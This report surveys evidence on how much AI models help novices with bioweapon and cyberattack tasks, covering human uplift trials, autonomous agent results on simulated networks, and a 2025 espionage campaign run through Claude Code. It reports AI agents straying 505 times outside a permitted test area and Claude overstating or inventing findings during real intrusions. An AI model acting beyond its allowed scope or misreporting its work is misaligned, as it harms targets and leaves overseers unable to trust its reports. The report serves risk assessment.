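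Much of the failure happened before anyone needed laboratory skill, and the models' bad advice contributed to it. This weakens one popular explanation of the trial, that AI failed to help because laboratory skill can't be learned from text. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the important mistakes they found, and that these models handle badly worded questions much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, because they often ask once and follow the answer they get, whereas an expert can rephrase the question until the answer makes sense.

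Better advice might have roughly doubled the number of people in the AI group who completed the DNA task. Sixty people in that group got as far as requesting materials. If all 60 had started from a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a workable plan in 2025 may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only one of the five tasks, and most people would still have failed at it.

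There seems to be no published repeat of the trial with newer models. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of one, and the median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These predictions are very close to the 2025 result, and the forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis. They look low for models that no longer make the errors identified in that analysis, though the same forecasters' predictions for the first trial were much too high.

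Developers have mostly tested people's written plans instead. As of July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven major developers, Anthropic, with a trial comparing people with and without its AI. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports score improvements of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. Participants in the Active Site trial had access to both models. A plan can score much higher and still fail, so the two results are consistent.

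Anthropic ran a further trial for its April 2026 system card (safety report) on Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates wrote out a virology procedure with a model's help. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, their work contained an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete procedure. The averages are evidently noisy, since Opus 4.5 did better than its successor.

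If a single critical failure ruins a procedure and failures are scattered at random, a fall from an average of 6.6 failures to 4.3 raises the chance of a procedure with none from about 0.14% to about 1.4%, a tenfold increase. Another fall of the same size would raise it to about 14%. The assumption of randomness is crude, since failures surely cluster in the same people's work and some procedures must be much better than the average. But the calculation shows why a trial could find no complete procedures for several models in a row and then find quite a few.

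Anthropic credits its models with a greater effect than the published laboratory trials have shown. *Claude Fable 5*, a repost of its June 2026 system card, says that a version of the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of a later system card, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with only basic technical training. The review also urges the company to run larger tests with people. None of the hands-on trials described here shows that large an effect on novices. Anthropic may still be right to act as though such an effect exists, since the models in the biggest trial are now more than a year old.

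OpenAI's latest tests mainly measure what models do without a novice. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the model ran a simulated laboratory by itself, handling samples and recovering from mistakes during what would have been several weeks of harmless work. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. Two experts in pandemic science also questioned the model as a non-specialist might, and judged it weak at devising new threats. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks on interpreting ambiguous images and failed experiments from ordinary laboratory work. If automated equipment takes over more of the manual work, beginners' lack of manual skill will offer less protection, whatever a repeat of the 2025 trial would show.

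The result from mid-2025 is therefore still good evidence that a high test score can overstate what a novice will achieve. When the trial began, o3 was already scoring about twice as high as experts on virology troubleshooting questions, but the AI group finished no more often than the control group. Mythos Preview has since scored 57.4% on that test, compared with 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, but those scores alone are weak evidence of how much either model would help in a laboratory. The trial's estimate of how much AI helps a novice is out of date, and is most likely too low for today's models.

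### Experts first, or novices in greater numbers

Some biosecurity researchers think that novices are the wrong people to test. An expert knows what to ask, recognises a bad answer and may need help with only one difficult step, so experts should benefit from a new model well before novices do. On this view, a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will get its warning only after more capable people have been using the same abilities for some time.

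The opposing argument is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2, or most likely nobody, among the roughly 200,000 with doctorates in biology. The experts would pose as much total danger as the novices only if each expert were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each novice. If an expert's chance were 50%, novices would pose the same total danger with a chance of one in 3,000 each.

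The calculation has clear weaknesses. It assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to do harm. If long training also teaches a moral code, as some argue, experts are even less of a danger than the calculation implies. But the FBI concluded that a scientist in the US government's biodefence programme sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, so the number of dangerous experts is not zero. The calculation also assumes that every would-be killer makes an attempt, whereas most novices who want to do harm would presumably choose a simpler method or give up early. Finally, people with a first degree in biology or a year or two in a laboratory fall between the two groups. They far outnumber people with doctorates and are much more competent than beginners.

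An expert can throw away nine bad suggestions and use the tenth, so if experts are the main danger, misuse could begin soon after a model first becomes capable of the hard step, while it still fails most of the time. If novices are the main danger, misuse should begin only once the model is reliable, because novices often can't spot the bad suggestions. But if 300 people try, even a low chance of success for each would add up. That requires them to keep trying after failures, and in biology failures are expensive and often hard to detect.

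The trials offer only limited help in choosing between these views. Everyone in the Active Site trial had little experience, so its finding that prior experience made no clear difference to the benefit of AI can't be extended to experts. Anthropic's trial with trained biologists is more relevant. If experts had already been getting reliable help by April 2026, some should have produced a complete procedure, and none did. But they were writing a whole procedure, while the argument about experts concerns someone who is stuck on one step of work they otherwise understand.

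Aum Shinrikyo fell somewhere between a lone novice and a professional laboratory. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, some with scientific training, and common estimates put its assets in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Between 1990 and 1995 it made roughly ten attempts at biological attacks, none of which is known to have killed anybody. It reportedly spent around $30 million on its chemical programme. Its nerve agent attack in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen, and over 5,000 sought treatment. A well-funded group can therefore fail repeatedly and still kill people with unreliable methods. Unlike most individuals, Aum had enough money and people to keep going after each failure.

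Aum's record counts against the view that unreliability alone is protective. It gives some support to the idea that AI would matter first to organised groups with some training, since a group that already makes repeated attempts gains from any increase in the chance that one of them works. But it is a single case from thirty years ago, and nobody knows how Aum would have used a modern model.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at SecureBio, make a different objection in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that security specialists rely too much on novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people are supposed to gain only through practice. In their view, foundational laboratory skills let people do more than is usually assumed. The Active Site control group partly supports them. More than half of those novices learned to grow cells using only the internet,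 although Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. But over 80% of the group failed at each of the three hardest tasks.

Laboratory trials with experts could settle more of the disagreement between the two camps. Experts differ so much that two randomly chosen groups might not be comparable unless the groups were large. Each expert could instead do one task with AI and a similar task without it, with half of them using AI first, so that each person's two results can be compared. METR expects such trials to be harder than the one with novices, partly because expert teams are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

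Time is the other obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, alongside the quicker tests developers run before a release. It also recommends that developers build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them. Even on that schedule, trials with either experts or beginners would usually describe models that people had already been using for months.

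## A trial of AI help for inexperienced hackers

A novice hacker avoids most of the difficulties that stopped novices in the biology trials. All the work happens on a computer, a person who fails in a simulation loses only time, and they can often see immediately whether an attack has worked. Hacking was therefore a good area in which to test whether the AI models of 2025 could make beginners dangerous.

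### Three attacks of increasing difficulty

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest trial of this kind described here, which AISI commissioned the RAND Corporation to run. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks that involved network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND gave a randomly chosen half of them access to AI. The trial used three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete break-in, and some were much harder than others.

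The trial compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Neither group was made up of expert attackers, because AISI wanted to study less skilled people. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released between February and August 2025. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, says that participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours.

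Random assignment improved on some earlier work. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a study of 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts. Each spent an hour attempting attacks with the help of a search engine, then another hour with both a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. Someone who did better in the second hour might have benefited from practice rather than from the model.

| Estimated effect of AI in RAND's trial | Novices | Technical participants |
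|---|---|---|
| Share completing the easiest attack | Up 18 percentage points | Up 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. RAND says its estimates for completing attacks were generally not statistically significant, and the speed gains weren't significant either. RAND reports the 2.2-fold gain in speed for novices who completed a challenge. It doesn't tie that gain to the easiest attack, though secondary accounts sometimes do.

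An 18-point gain is uncertain in a trial of this size. As a rough calculation, suppose that half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that 30% of those without AI succeeded. The 95% confidence interval would then run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 39. The 13-point difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain is even less certain, with a margin of error of about 31 points either way on similar assumptions. RAND therefore says only that the larger estimates for novices "may be indicative" of AI narrowing differences in skill, as other studies have found.

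Refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial tested models with their safeguards in place, so it probably understates how much the same models could help without them.

### Why only the easiest attack showed a gain

The results could mean that AI in 2025 helped people only with attacks they could nearly manage already, but a similar pattern would appear if AI helped equally with every attack. Suppose AI roughly doubles the odds of success on each one. Where 40% of people succeed without it, about 58% succeed with it, a gain of 18 points. Where 1% succeed without it, about 2% succeed with it. In a group of 78 people, that is less than one extra success, which no trial of this size could detect.

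The lack of a measured gain on the harder attacks is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help with them, but much better evidence that any help wasn't enough for novices to carry them out. The second finding was more important for anyone worried about such attacks in late 2025, and it doesn't depend on a significance test.

As with the virology procedures in Anthropic's trial, people can improve a lot while their completion rate stays near zero, so completed attacks are a poor warning sign. Measuring a task that some people can already do gives an earlier signal. RAND recommends focusing measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could increase successful attacks relatively quickly.

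Within the attack chains, AI helped novices most on the first questions. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and thinks AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. AI also helped most at the start in the biology trial. Part of the pattern could arise because everyone attempts the opening steps of a chain but only those who complete them reach the later ones, so the hacking trial had less evidence about later steps.

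AI help may affect motivation as well as capability. A person who would have given up after an hour may keep trying if a chatbot always has another suggestion. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers and to keep patching known flaws.

### Success and speed for an attacker with many targets

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift", a larger number of attacks "volume uplift", and the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims "target uplift". In its estimates, no single factor is the most important across nine kinds of attack, and AI doesn't consistently help low-skilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

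If AI makes every attempt 2.2 times as fast, an attacker with unlimited targets gets 2.2 times as many successes a week, the same gain as raising the success rate from 20% to 44%. But RAND measured speed only among people who completed a challenge, so its results don't show whether AI also shortens failed attempts, which take up an attacker's time too.

The table shows how much difference this makes. It uses invented times of four hours for a successful attempt without AI and the full eight hours for a failed one. It also applies RAND's 18-point gain to attempts, although RAND measured it across people.

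| Average hours of work per success | Attacker who succeeds 20% of the time | Attacker who succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 36 | 6 |
| Successful attempts 2.2 times as fast | 34 | 3.8 |
| Success rate 18 points higher | 17 | 4.2 |

For somebody who usually fails, faster successes save almost no work, while the higher success rate cuts the work by more than half. For somebody who usually succeeds, speed becomes slightly more valuable. A novice therefore benefits mainly from a higher success rate at first, and from speed once the method works. This doesn't apply to a novice who can recognise a hopeless attempt early and move on, because failures then take much less time.

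Success also matters more to a beginner because someone who can't complete an attack gains nothing from trying it on more targets. Once that person has a working method, it may work on many other systems with the same flaw, and speed then largely determines how many victims there are. The bulk attackers in Allodi and colleagues' data reused the same exploit in this way for years. Working faster is little help against a single guarded target if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

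Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that both kinds of gain lower the expected cost of a successful break-in and so make more targets worth attacking. In its example, a company with 50 employees is fairly safe from expert intruders, even with poor defences, because they have more valuable targets. Cheap attacks would remove that protection. The argument follows from the economics in the earlier cases, but Irregular supports it with tests of AI models and does not count how many small companies have been attacked.

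Another weakness of RAND's speed estimate is that it compares only the people who finished. Randomisation made the two groups comparable at the start, but the finishers may not be. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, they probably took longer than the strong ones and lowered the AI group's average speed. The true gain for a given person could then be larger than 2.2, though the estimate is so uncertain that the gain could also be much smaller.

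### Eight tasks chosen for beginners

Che, Poveda and colleagues presented a smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. "Script kiddie" is hackers' slang for someone who relies on programs that more skilled people wrote. The researchers tested 10 models from mid-2025 on eight tasks that low-skilled attackers might realistically try, each divided into steps. They then had 38 novices make 101 attempts, some with code from AI models and some with only the internet.

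People with AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71. They completed more steps than the internet group on seven of the eight tasks. If AI made no difference and each task were an independent coin toss, a result at least that favourable would happen about 3.5% of the time. The tasks weren't fully independent, because many people attempted several of them.

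A second analysis, which estimated the effect for each task and then combined the estimates, gave a less clear result. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with AI gets further than a randomly chosen person without it, with an interval of 46% to 72%. That interval includes 50%, which would mean no difference. Che and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to having only eight tasks, which is plausible, since 101 attempts leave about 13 per task.

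Like RAND's study, this one found that AI gave beginners some help on tasks they had a realistic chance of doing. But it measured how far participants got through the steps, and as in the biology trial, getting further doesn't necessarily mean finishing.

Weaker participants benefited most. Among people who worked both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. This matches RAND's larger estimates for novices, though some of it could be chance. People who do badly on one set of tasks tend to do better on the next even without help, so ranking people by their results without AI would exaggerate how much the weakest gained.

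### What AI agents changed

Neither trial shows what a beginner can do now, because both tested models from 2025 and RAND's participants had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, which an agent does for its user. In a follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models that were publicly available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in less than an hour, at a total cost of under $20. The prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person did little besides deal with frozen processes.

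RAND published the human trial in May 2026 and the follow-up four weeks later, so the trial's main result was already out of date when it was published. Attacks that almost nobody could complete with a 2025 chatbot now required only installing a program and waiting. Ease of use had improved greatly within about eight months of the release of the newest models in the trial.

The follow-up changed the models and also let the AI act directly, so it can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. A 2025 model working as an agent might also have solved some of the challenges. If so, the human trial partly measured how hard it is to carry out an attack through a chat window.

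It also shows that the agent could solve each challenge, but not how often it would succeed over many runs. In one case a model built on progress that a different model had already made on the target, so at least one of the reported times or costs is probably too low for a fresh attempt. At these prices, the success rate hardly matters for attacks that can fail without consequences. Even if only one run in ten had worked, a success on every challenge would have cost about $200 on average. The success rate would matter against live defenders, which the simulated systems didn't have. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that tests of attack alone leave out how AI helps defenders.

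In the follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues conclude that an agent can now write and run working code for a known flaw on demand. This would give beginners something like the older packaged exploits, but for flaws that nobody had packaged. Attackers would still have to find victims worth attacking.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence about people working with an agent. The study paired 40 participants by their experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. One person in each pair used Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, and the other had no AI. Participants each had eight hours to explore the same simulated network and earned points for the security problems they found.

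The AI users averaged 66 points, compared with 27 for the others, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, though the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI. Thirteen of the 20 AI users found a problem on the internal network, which outsiders couldn't reach directly, compared with three of the 20 without AI. These differences are much larger than those RAND found, but the participants here had more relevant experience and a newer tool.

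The same agent running by itself scored 76, more than the average person using it, but did not get into the internal network. Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI together can get further than either alone. The AI users stepped in 1,131 times, or about 57 times each, most often to tell the agent what to do next. But the agent ran by itself only once, and an agent that got inside 65% of the time, as the AI users did, would still fail in about one run out of three.

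AI also made people less careful about which machines they targeted. The AI users made 505 attempts on targets outside the permitted area, while the others made eight. Criminals have no permitted area, but an agent that strays across a network is probably more likely to set off an alarm. A tool that improves an attacker's chances against an unmonitored network could therefore reduce them against a monitored one.

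There still seems to be no published trial of novices using AI agents from late 2026 to carry out attacks. In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that progress in AI had changed their risks. A repeat of RAND's trial would now need harder targets and people defending them, because an agent can already finish the original attacks for a beginner.

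## The UK's simulated network attacks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attacks and defences. AISI uses ranges to test whether an AI agent can carry out a whole break-in without human help. RAND's follow-up to its novice trial showed only that an agent could solve each challenge. AISI runs each model several times on the same network, so its results also show how often the model succeeds.

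### Occasional success on The Last Ones

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten runs. No earlier model had completed it.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten runs. The April version had got stuck in the office-computing part of Cooling Tower, so AISI drew no firm conclusion about how well that version could attack industrial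 equipment.

Ten runs give only a rough idea of a success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would have at least three more successes about 13% of the time. The published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones are just as imprecise. gentic.news reports two successes in ten, from AISI's first report on the model, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three in ten, from the May report.

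How much it matters that the success rate rose from 30% to 60% depends on whether the attacker can retry. If runs are independent, an attacker who can retry freely needs nine runs at the April model's 30% rate for a 95% chance of at least one success, and four runs at 60%. Against an unguarded network, the April model was therefore already nearly as useful as a reliable one, since it needed only five more runs of computing. An attacker with only one try would fail 70% of the time with the April model.

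The share of completed runs also leaves out a lot of partial progress. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in April. Since three of its ten runs covered all 32, the other seven averaged about 18. If the risk of failure were the same at every step, a model that finishes 30% of its runs would average only about 12 steps in the failed ones. Mythos Preview therefore seems to have met its main obstacles fairly late.

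Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps, halfway through the attack, and never finished. Counting only completed attacks would have given it a score of zero. People in the novice trials also made progress well before they completed anything.

These rates also depend on AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run. A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens. An attacker who could pay for more might therefore have had a higher success rate with the same model.

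### From no successes to every run

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Last Ones has a deliberate route for a model to find. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026) explain in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* that Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find a way in that nobody had planted.

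On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The table gives the figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
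| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long and cost $168. The typical figures are a better guide to what an attacker would have to spend, though even $168 would hardly deter one.

Once a model succeeds every time, its success rate can't measure further improvement. The two Astra models have almost identical results in the second column, but the newer one needed a little over a third of the older one's time. An attacker with many targets can therefore use one agent to attack nearly three times as many networks in a month.

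Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The best models went through a stage of succeeding sometimes on The Last Ones, but no model that AISI tested was at that stage on Zero Energy. OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to succeeding on every attempt between one tested model and the next, which were released only months apart. By comparison, a rise from 10% to 80% success on METR's averaged curve takes about six doublings of the time horizon, or 21 months at the current pace.

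This is the clearest evidence so far against counting on a long warning period. A company that plans to strengthen its safeguards when a model succeeds in three runs out of ten may never test a model with that success rate. It is also a real example of the abrupt change that METR's averages did not rule out.

The jump may look more sudden than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol could have had a low success rate rather than none, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail a dozen runs in a row 28% of the time. AISI has not yet reported results on Zero Energy for other companies' models, and one of them might have been succeeding occasionally in the summer. Developers can also test intermediate versions of their models between releases. The two versions of Mythos Preview, a month apart, fell in the middle of the range on The Last Ones. A developer that tested such versions on a hard enough network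 might get a warning that outsiders would miss, though probably a short one.

### What 12 successes in 12 runs establish

If a model's true success rate is p and its runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds 12 times out of 12 is p¹².

| True success rate | Chance of 12 successes in 12 runs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 89% |

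A model that succeeded half the time would almost never produce this result. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would produce it 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on this network at least 78% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, with 11 successes, the lower bound is 76%. If the newer model is at least as reliable as the older one, which seems likely, all 23 successes can be used to estimate its success rate, which raises its lower bound to 88%.

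That is enough to call the model reliable by the standard of most AI tests, but not to establish a success rate of 99%, or even 90%. This matters for attackers with a lot to lose. In the earlier break-even example, an attacker who stood to lose ten times as much from failure as they would gain from success needed a success rate of 91%. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate may well be higher than that, but 12 runs are too few to establish it.

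Showing a rate above 90% with the same confidence would take 29 successes in a row, and showing a rate above 99% would take 299. At the median price per run, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 in model use, which a government institute could afford. Faults in the test would be a harder problem. GPT-6 Astra has 11 results because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. Leaving that run out is reasonable, but counting it as a failure would have reduced the lower bound from 76% to 66%. A few such judgements could easily decide whether a model appears to reach 99%.

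The bigger limitation is that all 12 attempts took place on one company's network. As evidence about the share of similar networks on which the model would succeed, Zero Energy is a single success in a single trial, which by the same method rules out only shares below 5%. That is too pessimistic in practice, because AISI didn't build the network around a weakness and had experts check the design. Still, a model that is completely dependable against one network can be useless against the next, just as GPT-5 always succeeded at some two-hour tasks and always failed at others.

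### How Zero Energy differs from a real company

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results are closer to what an attacker could do with an unprotected model of the same ability than to what a member of the public could do with the released versions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, are some months behind the best closed models. On a set of AISI's narrower tasks, one open-weight model did about as well as the best closed models had four months earlier.

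Automated security software ran on the network's computers, but no person or AI system responded to alerts, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The median successful run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give a real security team most of a day to notice an intruder. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI planned to build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy adds better defences, but it does not yet include people who can remove an attacker.

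A configuration error also gave the models an unintended foothold inside the network, which let them skip the first stage of the attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head start. The head start makes the success rates less impressive, because a model that had to break in from outside might have failed sometimes. But it does little to explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time.

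Zorz lists several other ways AISI's set-up made the task easier or less realistic. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly with the simulation. The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models also only had to gain control of one part of the network, while a criminal would then have to steal something or extort a payment without getting caught.

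Some differences may have made Zero Energy harder than a typical company. It had no real employees who might make mistakes and no neglected old equipment. It was also small, and everything ran on the company's own computers, which AISI says is unusual now that most organisations depend on cloud services. AISI thinks better software around the models, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

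Some of these differences would raise the real-world success rate and others would lower it, so nobody can estimate it by subtracting a few percentage points from the simulated one. The lack of defenders probably matters most. A wrong move on Zero Energy wastes some time and a few dollars, but in a guarded network it might end the attack. A model that reaches its goal after a day of noisy experiments could therefore succeed every time on Zero Energy and rarely in a guarded network.

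### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on three sets of challenges and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. One set, CyScenarioBench, contains ten long scenarios in which a model has to plan an attack, adapt and recover from mistakes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten, but its average success rate was 59%.

The first number measures peak capability, and the second is closer to a measure of reliability. The model never completed one scenario, so its average over the other nine was about 66%. It therefore still failed roughly one run in three on scenarios it had shown it could complete. Those failures may not have been evenly spread, which would matter a great deal to an attacker who had to choose one scenario and had only one attempt. For example, the model might have succeeded every time on five scenarios and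 about 22% of the time on the other four.

A second set consists of 22 shorter challenges in three areas. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the third area, evading defences and detection, its average success rate was 52%, so both of the challenges it never solved must have been in that area.

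The third set, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular gave the same tests to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed on Zero Energy, so the two models can be compared across several kinds of work.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AISI), successful runs | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
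| Finding and exploiting flaws, average success | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion, average success | 51% | 52% |

The same step from one model to the next looks like a sudden jump in the first row, steady progress in the next two and almost no change in the last. A model either beats a single network or doesn't, so gradual improvement may show up as a sudden change from failure to success. The average over 226 challenges, some easy and some hard, rises as the model solves more of them. A large collection is therefore better for early warning than one difficult network, even though the network is more realistic.

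The flat result for evasion matters for judging Zero Energy. Between these two models, success at breaking in rose enormously on AISI's range, while success at avoiding defences barely changed on Irregular's tests. There are only 22 short challenges altogether, so the evasion figures rest on few tasks. But they suggest that GPT-6 Astra's perfect record against an undefended network would not carry over to one with an alert security team. On the cost-of-failure view, criminals who attack poorly watched companies should benefit from this model well before anyone who needs to stay hidden for weeks.

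Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The model solved none of FrontierCyber's "Elite" challenges. This seems to conflict with its success against Zero Energy's strong defences. It may have succeeded there because a whole network offers far more places to look for a mistake than a single well-protected product does. The unintended foothold may also have helped.

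People are not very good at predicting which challenges will be hard for a model. Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by expected difficulty, yet GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" ones and only 30% of the "Medium" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had done slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. If experts can't reliably rank tasks by difficulty for current models, they will struggle to predict which dangerous task the next model will suddenly be able to do.

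### How fast cyber tasks are getting longer

AISI also estimates time horizons for cybersecurity, much as METR does for software work. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

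These estimates have since become hard to update. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow set, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, AISI could no longer have calculated a reliable horizon. A serious attacker might also use far more tokens than the limit allows. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times the limit.

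If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and the fivefold gap METR found between its two horizons applies, new models would take about 11 months to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length. Results on AISI's separate set of expert-level security challenges are roughly consistent with that delay. No model could complete any of them before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

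Success rates rose much faster on the ranges. On The Last Ones, about a month separated the first report of a completed attack from a success rate of 60%, although some of that rise may be chance. On Zero Energy, AISI recorded no delay. A government or company that plans around the average might therefore expect most of a year between occasional and dependable success, but have only a few weeks for the kind of network it is trying to protect.

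## AI-assisted attacks from 2025 to 2026

Tests on simulated networks show what an AI agent can do, but not whether anyone will use it against a real, defended target. Evidence about real attacks comes from three kinds of sources that each see only part of what happens: AI companies that monitor their own customers, governments that help victims, and firms that count exploited software flaws.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

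In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company has "high confidence" in this attribution. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the activity, Anthropic banned the accounts while it investigated the campaign's extent.

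Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to start exploiting a weakness, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the figures were two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. At those rates, one operator could in principle supervise around 20 such jobs at once. In a case Anthropic found three months earlier, a person was still directing the work.

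Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The group had to check every result carefully. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but doesn't report how often Claude's claims were false.

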